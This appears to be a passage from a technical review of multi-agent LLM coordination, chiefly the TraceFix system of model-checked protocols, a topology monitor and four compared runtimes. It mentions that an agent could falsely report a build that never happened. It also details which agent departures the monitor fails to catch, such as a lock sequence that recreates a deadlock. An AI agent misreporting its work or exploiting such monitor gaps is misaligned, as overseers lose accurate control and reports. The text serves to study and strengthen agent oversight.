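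Git compares text without analyzing what it means. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of one developer who changes an interface while another writes code that calls the old version. Suppose B's job is now to add a file that calls the helper A is renaming. The changes are in different files, so the merge succeeds, but the program breaks. If the agents had worked one after the other, the call would use the new name, either because B wrote it that way or because A updated it. The merged program matches neither order, so the run isn't serializable, even though no work was lost.

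UT Austin's slides include a test for this danger. If *R* is the set of files a task reads and *W* the set it writes, tasks A and B are independent when

*W*ᴀ ∩ (*R*ʙ ∪ *W*ʙ) = ∅ and *W*ʙ ∩ (*R*ᴀ ∪ *W*ᴀ) = ∅

Here A writes `utils.py` and B reads it, so the tasks fail the test. The test requires knowing the files in advance, and agents often don't know them. According to the slides, tasks can also depend on a shared assumption that is still changing, even if they use different files.

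Carlini's 16 agents could each take a different test while the compiler was failing many of them. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Neither the lock files nor the separate copies prevented this.

Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it broke, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed down the cause. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

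A clean merge can still break a program, so teams also need to run tests when they merge code. Late in the project, Carlini's agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini added automatic tests with stricter enforcement to block such changes. Checking was easier for Martin's team because a proof checker verifies every step, while ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

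Merging can become a bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that its merges had risen from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September, and that source control had become its biggest development bottleneck. At 30,000 merges a day, a change arrives every 2.9 seconds on average, so if the company tested each merged version before admitting the next change, each test would have to finish within that time.

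### Resources that agents cannot copy

Separate copies work for files because an agent can easily duplicate them, throw away a bad version and merge a good one. It can't do this with a laboratory instrument. Two agents may have their own copies of a microscope's control script, but they still share the microscope. If one moves the stage while the other is taking an image, it spoils the image, and merging can't recover it. A version check could reject an out-of-date command before it runs, but it can't restore a sample that an earlier command has already heated.

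An agent therefore needs exclusive use of the instrument for a whole procedure, including the time it spends thinking between steps. Long-held locks like this slowed Cursor's team. Computing hardware can pose the same problem. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic could give each agent its own virtual machine, but a laboratory with one microscope has to make its agents take turns. If an agent fails to release the microscope, it sits idle until somebody notices.

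## TraceFix: a verified protocol and a monitor that checks each operation

Agents that share a laboratory instrument can't each work on a copy of it, so they need a protocol that works regardless of the order in which events happen. Xia and colleagues, at Rutgers University, built TraceFix for such resources, and its test tasks include a drug laboratory, a chip factory and a software build server. A language model writes the protocol, a model checker searches it for faults, and the language model repairs it until the checker finds none. While the agents run, a topology monitor checks every coordination operation they attempt.

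The approach works because checking a protocol is easier than writing one. The writer has to foresee every order in which several agents might act, which is hard for both people and language models. A model checker goes through those orders mechanically. When it finds a fault, it produces a counterexample, the exact series of steps that leads to the fault.

### From a task description to prompts

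TraceFix has six stages. The agents start work only in the last one.

1. A design model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments) reads a description of the task and writes the topology.
2. It writes a short program for each agent in PlusCal, containing the agent's sends, receives and lock operations in order.
3. The model checker TLC searches every state that the programs can reach together.
4. If TLC finds a fault, the design model gets the counterexample and edits the programs. Stages 3 and 4 repeat until TLC finds nothing wrong.
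5. TraceFix copies each verified program word for word into the system prompt of the agent concerned, which holds its standing instructions.
6. The agents run, and the topology monitor rejects any coordination operation that the topology doesn't list.

PlusCal is a language for writing algorithms that looks like a simple programming language. A translator turns PlusCal into TLA+, a mathematical language that describes a system as the set of all its possible runs, each a sequence of states. The tool TLC checks whether a property holds in all of those runs. Leslie Lamport, who developed both languages, explains in *A Simple Example* that labels divide a PlusCal program into steps. Each step runs from one label to the next, and no other process can act during it.

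PlusCal also has an "either/or" statement, which lets a program take any of several branches. TraceFix uses it where an agent will have to make a judgment, such as whether to accept a draft or ask for a revision. TLC tries every branch, so a verified protocol is safe however often an agent picks each one, provided that it stays within the branches in its program. The check doesn't use probabilities, and Lamport notes in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that TLA+ can't express a claim such as "99% of runs end correctly".

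### The topology

The fragment below, in shortened notation, comes from the topology for a drug discovery task.

```
agents:     CHEMIST, FORMULATION_SCIENTIST, PROJECT_DIRECTOR
resources:  HPLC                 lock
            BIOLOGICAL_SAMPLES   counter, starts at 8
channels:   CHEMIST -> FORMULATION_SCIENTIST
                labels: compound, retry_compound
            PROJECT_DIRECTOR -> CHEMIST
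                labels: final_decision, retry, abort
```

HPLC is a machine that separates the chemicals in a sample, and only one agent may use it at a time. The counter tracks a limited stock of eight biological samples. Each channel carries messages in one direction and delivers them in the order they were sent. Sending always succeeds, but an agent that tries to receive from an empty channel waits. A channel may carry only the kinds of message named by its labels. The full topology has seven agents, four locks, one counter and twelve channels.

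Before model checking, a validator rejects any topology that has duplicate names, a channel to an undeclared agent, or two channels from the same sender to the same receiver.

Xia and colleagues say that the topology defines who may coordinate and the PlusCal programs define how. The fragment shows that the project director may send the chemist a `retry` message, but not whether the chemist must wait for the director's decision before sending out another compound. That rule belongs in the chemist's program. Repairs may change the programs but must preserve the topology. The topology later configures the monitor, so the checker and the monitor use the same list of agents, resources and channels.

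### What TLC checks

TLC checks four properties of the combined programs:

- Mutual exclusion: no two agents ever hold the same lock.
- No deadlock: the agents never reach a state in which some are unfinished and none can take a step.
- No lock left held: every lock is free once all the agents have finished.
- No message left unread: every channel is empty once all the agents have finished.

The second property concerns states in which no agent can move. If two agents block each other while a third is still working, TLC doesn't report a deadlock in that state. But it checks every path the third agent can take, and reports a deadlock if any of them ends with that agent finished or stuck. It would miss the two blocked agents only if the third could never stop.

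All four are safety properties. Xia and colleagues chose not to check liveness because many legitimate protocols contain loops with no fixed end. A protocol may let a reviewer keep rejecting a draft, and it would then fail a check that every run finishes. TLC can check liveness if the author adds a fairness condition, which rules out a process staying idle forever when it could take a step. Without one, Lamport explains, checking a model can show that a system does something wrong but not that it fails to do something it should. He adds that errors in what a system does are more common in practice than errors of omission, and harder to find.

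TLC also doesn't check the quality of the agents' work or whether the protocol suits the task. If every agent's program ended at its first step, the protocol would pass all four checks.

The default limit of three waiting messages per channel keeps the search finite, but in use the channels have no limit. To see whether the limit hid any faults, Xia and colleagues ran TLC on five hard tasks with many channels, using limits of three, five and seven and allowing 300 seconds per run. Four tasks passed at every limit, and the fifth ran out of time at every limit. Xia and colleagues argue that the four properties depend far more on the order of operations than on the number of waiting messages. That is plausible for these protocols, though the test left out the task with the most channels, a document-writing task with 24.

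### An analyst that leaves too early

One of the hard tasks, in which seven agents produce a survey paper, shows what a counterexample adds. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer accepts sections or sends them back, and an editor-in-chief assembles the paper. The topology has six locks and seventeen channels.

In the first draft of the protocol, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then finished. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps:

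1. The analyst serves all four researchers and exits.
2. The reviewer asks researcher D to revise.
3. Researcher D goes back to the start of its loop and sends the analyst a new request, which nobody will ever read.
4. Researcher D waits for new figures, the reviewer waits for D's revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

Lock ordering wouldn't prevent this deadlock, because it prevents circular waits and these waits form a chain that ends at an agent that has already left. The deadlock doesn't need especially unlucky timing either. Most of the 97 steps are probably ordinary progress on the paper, and the protocol fails whenever a researcher has to revise after the analyst has gone. A tester who tried only runs in which the reviewer accepted every first draft would miss the deadlock.

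The design model rewrote the analyst's program to take requests from any researcher in any order, and to finish only when every researcher had signaled that it was done. TLC then found a similar fault in the reviewer, which counted approvals and exited when it reached the expected number. The second repair replaced the count with a completion flag for each researcher. After that, TLC searched 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

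### Designing protocols for 48 tasks

Xia and colleagues tested the design stages on 16 kinds of task, each in easy, medium and hard versions. All 48 protocols eventually passed TLC's checks, 30 of them on the first attempt.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed first time | Total repairs | Most repairs for one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 16 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Hard | 16 | 4 | 21 | 4 |

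The repair loop matters because three quarters of the first drafts for the hard versions failed. Counterexamples gave the design model enough information to correct its own mistakes, usually in one or two rounds.

Deadlock prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts. Six of those 20 resembled the survey paper case, with a central agent exiting before the others had finished. Often a failed tool call made another agent resend a message after the central agent had already received the number of messages it expected and exited.

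Seven more came from an agent committing to one message source too soon. Suppose an editor can receive a message from either of two writers. If its program first picks a writer and then waits for that writer's message, it may pick the one who has nothing to send. The repair combines the choice and the receive into a single step, so the editor takes whichever message has arrived. Of the remaining nine repair attempts, five dealt with searches that ran out of time, three with errors in the PlusCal code and one with a message left unread.

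Nine of the tasks used only locks, and the design model got all of them right the first time by having agents take locks in alphabetical order. This is weaker evidence than nine independent successes, because the tasks come from only three families, including the dining philosophers. Two of those families are probably the same protocol with different names, since their state counts match at every size. Still, the other 39 tasks all involved messages, and only 21 of them passed at the first attempt. Developers may therefore need to worry more about messages than locks, at least when a capable model writes the protocol.

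Designing a protocol took about 594 seconds and $4.33 on average, or roughly eight hours and $208 for the whole benchmark. Most of the time went on the language model's work, because TLC needed less than a second for the median task and less than a minute for every final protocol. A developer designs a protocol once and can then run it many times. For comparison, Lamport quotes Amazon engineers as saying that newcomers needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ and get useful results.

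Checking times may not stay short as teams grow. In one of the lock-only families, TLC explored 525 states for three agents, about 33,000 for five and about 2.1 million for seven. This growth is close to 8ⁿ for *n* agents, so ten agents would have about a billion states. Checking took 57 seconds for seven agents and would take about eight hours for ten at the same speed. No task in the benchmark has more than seven agents. Anyone with dozens of agents would have to split them into groups that coordinate separately, or check a simplified protocol instead.

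### When a repair simplifies the task

When TLC ran out of time, the design model had no counterexample to work from, so it made the search smaller by lowering the limit on waiting messages or simplifying how agents retry after a failure. The simulated tools could still fail in the original ways, so an agent might have to retry in a situation that the verified protocol no longer covered. Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift. The proof remains valid for the simplified protocol, but it covers less of what the agents may face.

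The task that ran out of time at every message limit is probably a case of this. Technicians share lathes and mills, and switch machines when one is busy. The task needed three repairs, and the benchmark lists it as verified with about 775,000 states. Yet TLC didn't finish within 300 seconds when it ran the task with the default limit of three messages. The successful check must have used a lower limit or a simpler version of the protocol. TLC had found no fault when it timed out, but it left an unknown number of states unexplored.

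A repair prompted by a real deadlock can change the task too. One example comes from a software development task, the one mentioned earlier in which a developer agent and a testing agent (`CI_RUNNER`) could block each other. The relevant parts of their programs were, in simplified form:

```
before   DEVELOPER_A:  take REPO ... take BUILD_SERVER
         CI_RUNNER:    take BUILD_SERVER ... take REPO

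after    DEVELOPER_A:  take REPO ... release REPO
         CI_RUNNER:    take BUILD_SERVER ... release BUILD_SERVER
```

The repair removed the second lock from each program, so no circular wait can form. But a developer might hold the repository during a build so that nobody can change the code partway through, and the repaired protocol no longer provides that protection. Making both agents take `BUILD_SERVER` before `REPO` would have prevented the deadlock and kept that protection. Checking with TLC can't show which repair is better for the project, because both satisfy the four properties.

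### What the monitor lets through

At runtime, the verified programs exist only in the agents' prompts. The monitor checks each operation against the topology rather than against these programs. Xia and colleagues list four things it does not enforce: the order of steps, the order of locks, handshakes (whether an agent waits for a reply before going on) and how an agent listens for messages.

The gap between the verified protocol and the monitor can be stated exactly. Let Σ be the set of operations that the topology lists, each with its agent, its target and, for messages, its label. Three sets of sequences matter:

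- Σ\* contains every finite sequence of operations from Σ. The topology check accepts all of them, because it looks at one operation at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones.
- *M* contains the sequences in Σ\* that are still possible once locks and channels do their part, so that no agent gets a lock that another holds or receives a message that nobody has sent.
- *V* contains the sequences that the verified programs can produce, including unfinished ones.

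*M* contains every sequence in *V* and is usually much larger. TLC shows that no sequence in *V* leads to a deadlock. At runtime, the software keeps the agents within *M*, but staying within *V* depends on the agents following their prompts.

In the software task, if both agents may take and release both locks, Σ has eight operations, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences of length four. The repaired programs, run once each, also perform four operations in total, but these can interleave in only six ways. Many of the other sequences make no sense, such as releasing the same lock four times, but the topology check would accept them.

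One of those sequences is the original deadlock. Suppose that TLC has approved the repaired programs and both agents then depart from them.

| Step | Request | In the topology? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `DEVELOPER_A` takes `REPO` | Yes | Gets the lock |
| 2 | `CI_RUNNER` takes `BUILD_SERVER` | Yes | Gets the lock |
| 3 | `DEVELOPER_A` takes `BUILD_SERVER` | Yes | Waits for `CI_RUNNER` |
| 4 | `CI_RUNNER` takes `REPO` | Yes | Waits for `DEVELOPER_A` |

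The monitor rejects none of the four requests, and neither agent can now move. This outcome isn't necessarily likely, since agents didn't deadlock in any of nine test runs of this task, even with the faulty programs in their prompts.

A stricter list that specified which locks each agent may take would help in some cases. The topology format has no field for this, but the monitor can evidently apply a separate list to each agent, since it limited one researcher in the survey task to two of the six locks. If the repaired developer program never used the build server, such a list would stop step 3. It wouldn't help where both agents need both locks, as in the two-file example.

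The table also shows that mutual exclusion comes from the lock itself, which records its holder and makes the next agent wait. The topology check treats a request for `REPO` the same way whether the lock is free or taken. Two agents still couldn't hold `REPO` at once if the topology check were switched off. If ordinary non-blocking markers replaced the locks, the topology check wouldn't prevent two agents from holding `REPO` at once. Like the lock in Cursor's first design, `REPO` protects the code only if agents take it before making changes.

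Of the four properties that TLC verifies, a program enforces only mutual exclusion at runtime. Avoiding deadlocks, forgotten locks and unread messages depends on agents following their prompts. The topology check does catch some departures from the protocol, such as a message sent to the wrong agent or a label that doesn't exist.

### A program counter for each agent

Xia and colleagues propose closing the gap by giving each agent a program counter, which they describe as the most immediate next step. As Lamport shows, when the translator turns PlusCal into TLA+, it adds a variable, `pc`, that records the label each process has reached. During checking, TLC already uses this variable to follow every agent through its program. A monitor could keep the same record while the agents run.

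With a counter, the monitor would look up the agent's current label, find the operations the verified program allows next, and reject any others. After accepting an operation, it would advance the counter. In the table above, `DEVELOPER_A` has taken `REPO`, and the next lock operation in its repaired program is to release it. The monitor would therefore reject step 3, preventing the deadlock. At an either/or statement, the monitor would accept the first operation of any branch. If two branches began with the same operation, it would have to keep both positions until a later operation distinguished the branches.

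Following the program is a safety property, like the lock-order rule, so a monitor can enforce it just by accepting or rejecting operations. The monitor also doesn't need to plan for the whole team, because if each agent's operations follow its own program and the locks and channels behave as they do in the model, TLC has already covered the combined run, within the bounds of its search.

Van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre (2023), in *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols*, prove related results for monitors that can't inspect the internals of the programs they check. They start from one description of the whole protocol and generate a monitor for each participant. Each monitor is a finite state machine that tracks its participant's current position in the protocol and accepts only the messages allowed there. They prove that if each monitored participant correctly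 plays its part, the whole network follows the protocol, and that the monitors don't alter the behavior of such participants.

Their main example involves a server, a client and an authorization service. The server tells the client either to log in or to quit. After a login message, the client sends a password to the service, which tells the server whether it was correct, and the protocol starts again. If the server chooses to quit, the service receives no message and could wait forever for a password. The monitors prevent this by forwarding the server's choice to the service. The problem resembles the fault in the survey paper, where one agent depended on another that had left. TraceFix repaired that fault by adding completion signals to the agents' own programs, so the agents had to send the signals themselves.

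The proofs don't apply directly to language-model agents. Van den Heuvel and colleagues assume that a participant is never ready to send and receive at once, and that it never computes forever without communicating. An agent with a full set of tools may break the first assumption at any time, and an agent stuck in a loop of file edits breaks the second. On an error, their monitors also stop the participant and spread the error to all the others. For seven agents in the middle of a long job, refusing only the wrong request and letting the agent try again would usually be better.

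Even with program counters, the monitor couldn't release a lock held by an agent that had stopped, and an agent could repeat a rejected request forever, which replaces a deadlock with a livelock. Under the monitor, deadlocks and livelocks remained in 8.8% of runs with the stronger of two models. Xia and colleagues attribute them to the fact that the monitor didn't enforce step order, but some of those runs may have had other causes, such as an agent that stopped early.

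A counter also doesn't show whether an agent chose the right branch. A reviewer follows its program whether it accepts a bad section or sends it back. An agent could report a successful build that never happened if the program allows that message at that point.

Enforcing step order could also make some runs worse. If an instrument fails in a way that the verified program has no branch for, the present monitor lets the agent improvise with any listed operation, perhaps by asking another agent to repeat an earlier step. A monitor with program counters would reject that request, and the agent might have no permitted way to continue. Another system, Concordat, already enforces step order by offering agents only the tools that the protocol allows next. With either method, whoever writes the protocol has to foresee the failures that agents will need to recover from.

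## TraceFix: four runtimes compared on 48 tasks

Strict enforcement prevents some deadlocks but can stop agents from recovering when a tool fails. Xia and colleagues measured both effects by running the same 48 tasks under four runtimes, which are versions of the software that runs the agents and handles their coordination operations. Agents had the fewest deadlocks under the mediator but finished far more of their work under the topology monitor.

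### The four runtimes

- **Topology-monitored:** Each agent has its verified program in its prompt, plus tools for sending, receiving, and taking and releasing locks. The monitor rejects any operation that the topology doesn't list.
- **Prompt-only:** Agents have the same tools and prompts derived from the same protocol, but the monitor checks only that the requested tool exists.
- **Mediator-enforced:** A mediator handles all lock and channel operations for the agents, so an agent can't send a message on the wrong channel or take the wrong lock.
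- **Chat-only:** Agents talk in a shared chat room. They have no protocol, locks, channels or coordination tools.

The topology-monitored and prompt-only runtimes differ only in the topology check, so comparing them isolates the check's effect. The prompt-only and chat-only runtimes differ in several ways.

Each task runs in a simulated laboratory, kitchen or build server and has a list of objectives, such as a successful build or a completed review. Xia and colleagues also made tools fail on purpose (fault injection), running each task with no faults, one fault and two faults. Typical faults were a failed compilation, an instrument that wouldn't calibrate and a build server that timed out. An agent could retry after any of these.

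TraceFix repeated every combination three times with each of two OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and the weaker gpt-5-nano. This gives 48 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 3,456 runs, or 432 for each pairing of runtime and model.

### What the topology check adds

The table gives the results for gpt-5-mini. Average completion is the mean share of objectives met, and full completion is the share of runs that met every objective. Stuck runs are those that ended in deadlock or livelock. Contention is the share of tool calls in which an agent tried to use a resource that another agent held.

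| Runtime | Full completion | Average completion | Contention | Stuck runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology-monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Prompt-only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 7.3% | 21.1% |
| Mediator-enforced | 44.7% | 78.4% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Chat-only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 61.2% | 32.6% |

Full completion is 40 points higher under prompt-only control than under chat-only, and the topology check adds another 12. The 40-point difference can't be divided between the protocol and the coordination tools, because chat-only agents had neither. The scoring may also have disadvantaged chat-only agents, since Xia and colleagues give an emptied message channel as an example of an objective, and a chat room has no such channels.

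The published figures also imply a minimum share of runs that left work undone without getting stuck, which is the share of unfinished runs minus the share of stuck runs. The last column below gives average completion among unfinished runs, calculated from the two completion measures. For the mediator, it is (78.4 − 44.7) / 0.553, or about 61%.

| Runtime | Unfinished runs | Unfinished but not stuck | Objectives met in unfinished runs |
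|---|---|---|---|
| Topology-monitored | 18.5% | at least 9.7% | 43% |
| Prompt-only | 30.3% | at least 9.2% | 54% |
| Mediator-enforced | 55.3% | at least 50.8% | 61% |
| Chat-only | 70.7% | at least 38.1% | 65% |

The topology check raised full completion by 11.8 points and cut stuck runs by 12.3 points. The simplest explanation is that it helps agents finish by keeping them from getting stuck, and does little for runs that fail in other ways. For example, if an agent sends an approval to the wrong agent under prompt-only control, the message may go through, leaving the agent that needed it waiting forever. The monitor returns an error immediately, so the sender can correct the mistake.

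Enforcement can therefore help agents complete more work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar result for small programs that check a tool's arguments and the state of a database before each call. These checks raised task success by blocking changes that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task unrecoverable.

The monitor rejected 1,354 operations in its 432 runs with gpt-5-mini, or about three per run. This count excludes steps taken in the wrong order, which the monitor accepts. Agents that had a verified program in their prompts still regularly requested operations that the program didn't contain. In *DPBench*, by contrast, agents showed no sign of breaking the ordering rule, but they had shorter prompts and no other work to do.

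### What the mediator gains and loses

Out of every 100 runs, the mediator had about 4 fewer stuck runs than the topology monitor, but also about 37 fewer fully completed ones. Neither runtime had any lock violations, so by this measure the mediator protected shared resources no better than the monitor.

Suppose every fully completed run is worth 1, partial work is worth nothing, and a stuck run does harm worth *c* beyond the loss of its own result. The mediator is then the better choice only when 0.043*c* is greater than 0.368, which means a stuck run would have to do more than eight times as much harm as a completed run does good. That could be true of a run that leaves a furnace on or a database locked, but probably not of most office work.

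Xia and colleagues attribute the low completion to the mediator's rigidity. It cannot adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly, so some objectives remain unfinished. For example, if a chemist's HPLC machine fails to calibrate under the topology monitor, the chemist's agent gets an error and can retry, release the machine or ask a colleague to repeat an earlier step. Under a mediator that controls every message and lock, the agent can do these things only if the mediator provides for them.

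TraceFix also states that mediated runs often complete most of their objectives and stall on the last few. But unfinished runs under the mediator missed an average of about two in five objectives, which suggests a larger shortfall.

Tool failures may not fully explain these losses. The four runtimes kept the same ranking at every fault level, so the mediator apparently finished less work than prompt-only control even when the experimenters injected no faults. Tools can still fail without injected faults, for example when a model supplies the wrong arguments. The mediator's completion rate without injected faults would help settle the question, but the detailed results by fault level cover only the topology monitor.

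The explanation also conflicts with another claim by Xia and colleagues, that the verified protocol's retry and fallback branches keep the topology monitor's performance steady under faults. The mediator works from the same protocol, so it should have had those branches too. Perhaps this mediator doesn't connect a failed tool call to the right branch, which would be a problem with its implementation.

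### Other mediators can recover

Other mediators can be rigid too. *SiLR* (2026), which studies agents that run infrastructure such as power grids, notes that runtime mediation blocks unsafe actions but rarely enables recovery afterward. Its checker lets the agent propose another action from the same state after each rejection, so the agent can keep searching for an acceptable one.

A mediator can also undo what a failed operation has already done. *Atomix* (2026) describes a layer between agents and their tools that retries failed calls, reverses their effects where possible and prevents a retry from taking effect twice. On 30 customer-service tasks for a retailer, at a fault setting of 0.30, agents using the full system completed 57% of tasks without leaving stray changes or duplicate effects. With six alternative designs, including one that combined locks with rollback, they did so in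 0–7% of tasks.

Atomix helped most when a tool had done its work but failed before returning a result. The agent then can't tell whether to repeat the call. For example, an agent that charges a customer's card and receives an error might charge it again.

In *Cordon* (2026), a mediator holds back an agent's changes until they are ready to take effect. If something goes wrong, the mediator discards the changes and lets the agent carry out the steps needed to recover. In 15 scripted trials without a language model, the median rollback took about 4 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's inference time.

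These systems suggest that a mediator needn't reduce task completion as much as Xia and colleagues' did, but they don't show how one would perform on the 48 coordination tasks. The Atomix test used mostly sequential work, so agents seldom competed for resources. Rollback is also of limited use in a laboratory, where a program often can't undo an operation.

### Why mediated runs still get stuck

About 19 of 432 mediated runs (4.5%) ended in deadlock or livelock, even though TLC found no deadlock in the protocols and the mediator is supposed to make coordination violations impossible. These failures could still happen because the mediator's guarantee covers operations on locks and channels, but not the work an agent does between them.

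An agent might take a lock, call a tool that fails and then keep calling it, leaving the other agents waiting even though the mediator has performed every lock operation correctly. The program in the agent's prompt might also contain a loop that can repeat forever, which TLC's safety checks allow. Or the run might enter a situation missing from the verified protocol, which could happen in tasks where Xia and colleagues simplified retries to make the search finish. Their results don't separate deadlocks from livelocks, so it is hard to tell which cause matters most.

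The 4.5% also helps estimate how much the planned program counters would improve the topology monitor. The mediator performs every lock and channel operation itself, yet it still had about half as many stuck runs as the monitor. If runs got stuck for similar reasons in both runtimes, program counters would remove only about half of the monitor's stuck runs. The improvement could be larger if the mediator's rigidity caused most of its stuck runs.

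### Conflicts, steps and time

Contention rates understate the differences between runtimes, because agents made very different numbers of tool calls. Multiplying each rate by the average number of steps gives a rough count of conflicts per run with gpt-5-mini:

| Runtime | Contention | Steps per run | Conflicts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator-enforced | 1.9% | 53 | 1.0 |
| Topology-monitored | 3.2% | 62 | 2.0 |
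| Prompt-only | 7.3% | 70 | 5.1 |
| Chat-only | 61.2% | 203 | 124 |

Chat-only agents had 19 times the contention rate of agents under the topology monitor and about 60 times as many conflicts. Without the conflicts, they would have made about 79 calls per run, not far above the 65 under prompt-only control. Most of their extra calls were therefore failed attempts to use something another agent held. Part of the gap may exist because an agent that requests a held lock can wait for it after a single call, while an agent without locks has to keep trying.

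The next table gives the remaining measures for both models. Lock violations and rejected operations are totals over 432 runs. Only the topology monitor rejects operations for being outside the topology.

| Model | Runtime | Steps per run | Seconds per run | Lock violations | Rejected operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | Topology-monitored | 62 | 93 | 0 | 1,354 |
| gpt-5-mini | Mediator-enforced | 53 | 125 | 0 | – |
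| gpt-5-mini | Prompt-only | 70 | 136 | 8 | – |
| gpt-5-mini | Chat-only | 203 | 229 | 879 | – |
| gpt-5-nano | Topology-monitored | 71 | 107 | 0 | 2,350 |
| gpt-5-nano | Mediator-enforced | 61 | 144 | 0 | – |
| gpt-5-nano | Prompt-only | 84 | 163 | 42 | – |
| gpt-5-nano | Chat-only | 264 | 298 | 1,540 | – |

The mediator used the fewest steps but took 32 seconds longer than the topology monitor with gpt-5-mini. Its agents may have spent more time waiting, though the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

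The 8 and 42 lock violations under prompt-only control are surprising because those agents had the same lock tools as the agents under the topology monitor. Without the topology check, an agent might have been able to take a lock under a name that doesn't exist and then use the real resource. If so, the topology check also helps enforce mutual exclusion by ensuring that agents ask for the right lock.

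The steps and times for gpt-5-nano may be estimates, so they are poor evidence of how much a weaker model slows a team. The paper presents them as averages over 432 runs, but all eight equal the corresponding gpt-5-mini figure multiplied by a round number and then rounded. The multiplier is 1.15 for the topology monitor and the mediator, 1.2 for prompt-only control and 1.3 for chat-only. For example, gpt-5-mini took 203 steps and 229 seconds under chat-only. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 263.9 and 297.7, which match the published 264 steps and 298 seconds for gpt-5-nano. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to fit this pattern. The lock violations and rejected operations don't follow it.

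Topology-monitored execution had the best completion and the shortest time of the four runtimes, and it tied with the mediator on lock violations. The mediator had fewer stuck runs, less contention and fewer steps. These results contradict what Xia and colleagues state on their project page, that topology-monitored execution "matches or exceeds" the other three runtimes "across all metrics".

### Which differences are clear

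The results come without confidence intervals. If all the runs were independent, the difference in full completion between the topology monitor and the mediator would be 36.8 points, give or take 5.9. The difference in stuck runs would be 4.3 points, give or take 3.3. (Neither 4.5% nor 29.3% corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 432, so the experimenters may have left a few runs out of those figures.)

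But the runs aren't independent, because each runtime had nine attempts at each task with a given model. A task that is prone to deadlock will tend to produce several stuck runs. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, the usual correction multiplies the margin of error by

√(1 + (9 − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.1, the margin of error on the difference in stuck runs grows from 3.3 to 4.4 points. The interval then includes zero, so the mediator's advantage in avoiding deadlock could be due to chance. The difference in full completion remains clear even with *ρ* = 1, which gives a margin of about 18 points.

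The topology monitor's advantage over prompt-only control falls between these two cases. With *ρ* = 0.5, the reduction in stuck runs would remain clear, but the gain in full completion would be borderline. This correction may be too conservative, because all the runtimes faced the same tasks. Comparing them task by task would remove some of the variation and could narrow the intervals.

### The weaker model

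With gpt-5-nano in place of gpt-5-mini, average completion fell by about 15 points under the topology monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two runtimes. Chat-only lost the most, so prompt-only control probably lost about 30. Subtracting these losses from the gpt-5-mini results gives rough averages for gpt-5-nano:

| Runtime | gpt-5-mini | gpt-5-nano (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
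| Topology-monitored | 89% | 74% |
| Mediator-enforced | 78% | 63% |
| Prompt-only | 86% | 56% |
| Chat-only | 75% | 39% |

The stronger model completed more work under prompt-only control, which left it free to improvise, while the weaker model did better when the mediator handled its coordination.

Agents under the topology monitor lost about half as much from using a weaker model as prompt-only agents did. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol, but enforcement is the more likely reason, because both groups had instructions derived from the protocol and only one had the topology check. The monitor also rejected more operations with the weaker model, 5.4 per run compared with 3.1 for the stronger one.

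Enforcement might matter less as models improve. With gpt-5-nano, average completion was about 18 points higher under the topology monitor than under prompt-only control, but with gpt-5-mini it was only 3 points higher. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and gpt-5-mini still got stuck more than twice as often without the monitor. A developer who needs every objective met would have reason to keep the monitor even with the stronger model.

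### Injected faults

Under the topology monitor, gpt-5-mini's average completion fell from 94.8% with no injected faults to 84.5% with two. The overall average implies about 88.9% with one fault, so each fault lowered completion by roughly five points. Task difficulty also affected completion, with agents meeting 97.1% of objectives on easy tasks without faults and 75.0% on hard tasks with two.

These figures probably understate how hard it is to recover from failures outside a simulation. An agent could deal with the injected faults by retrying, but a broken instrument may stay broken for days. Each run also had at most two injected faults, while a team that works for a week will probably face many more.

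### Does verification itself help?

Comparing the four runtimes can't isolate the effect of verification, so Xia and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its effect. On 15 tasks, they gave agents either the protocol that passed TLC's checks or a version that failed them. All the agents ran under the topology monitor. Each version of each task ran three times at each of three fault levels, for a total of 270 runs.

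| Protocol | Stuck runs | Average completion |
|---|---|---|
| Failed TLC's checks | 31.1% | 72.6% |
| Passed TLC's checks | 14.1% | 82.1% |

Verification cut stuck runs by more than half, or 17 percentage points. This is the best evidence that model checking improves agents' behavior, because both groups had the same tools and monitor. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on that reduction would be about 10 points. But here too, nine runs per protocol share each task, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

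Agents with a protocol that had failed TLC's checks still avoided getting stuck in more than two thirds of runs. Some protocol faults appear only under particular timing, and others only after a tool has failed. The difference between protocols that passed the checks and those that failed was smallest when no faults were injected, so a developer who tests a protocol only with working tools could easily miss its faults.

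The effect was strongest on tasks where TLC had found a deadlock. Results were mixed on tasks where TLC had timed out. One of those tasks showed no difference between the two versions, and another showed only a moderate difference. This is expected because a timeout doesn't mean the original protocol was faulty, and simplifying the protocol can remove behavior that the agents need.

The 17-point reduction also shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because only 18 of the 48 tasks needed any repair. If verification had the same effect on all 18 and none on the rest, it would reduce stuck runs across the benchmark by about 6 points. That reduction is still worthwhile for a team that will run a protocol many times, particularly because nobody knows beforehand which first drafts are faulty.

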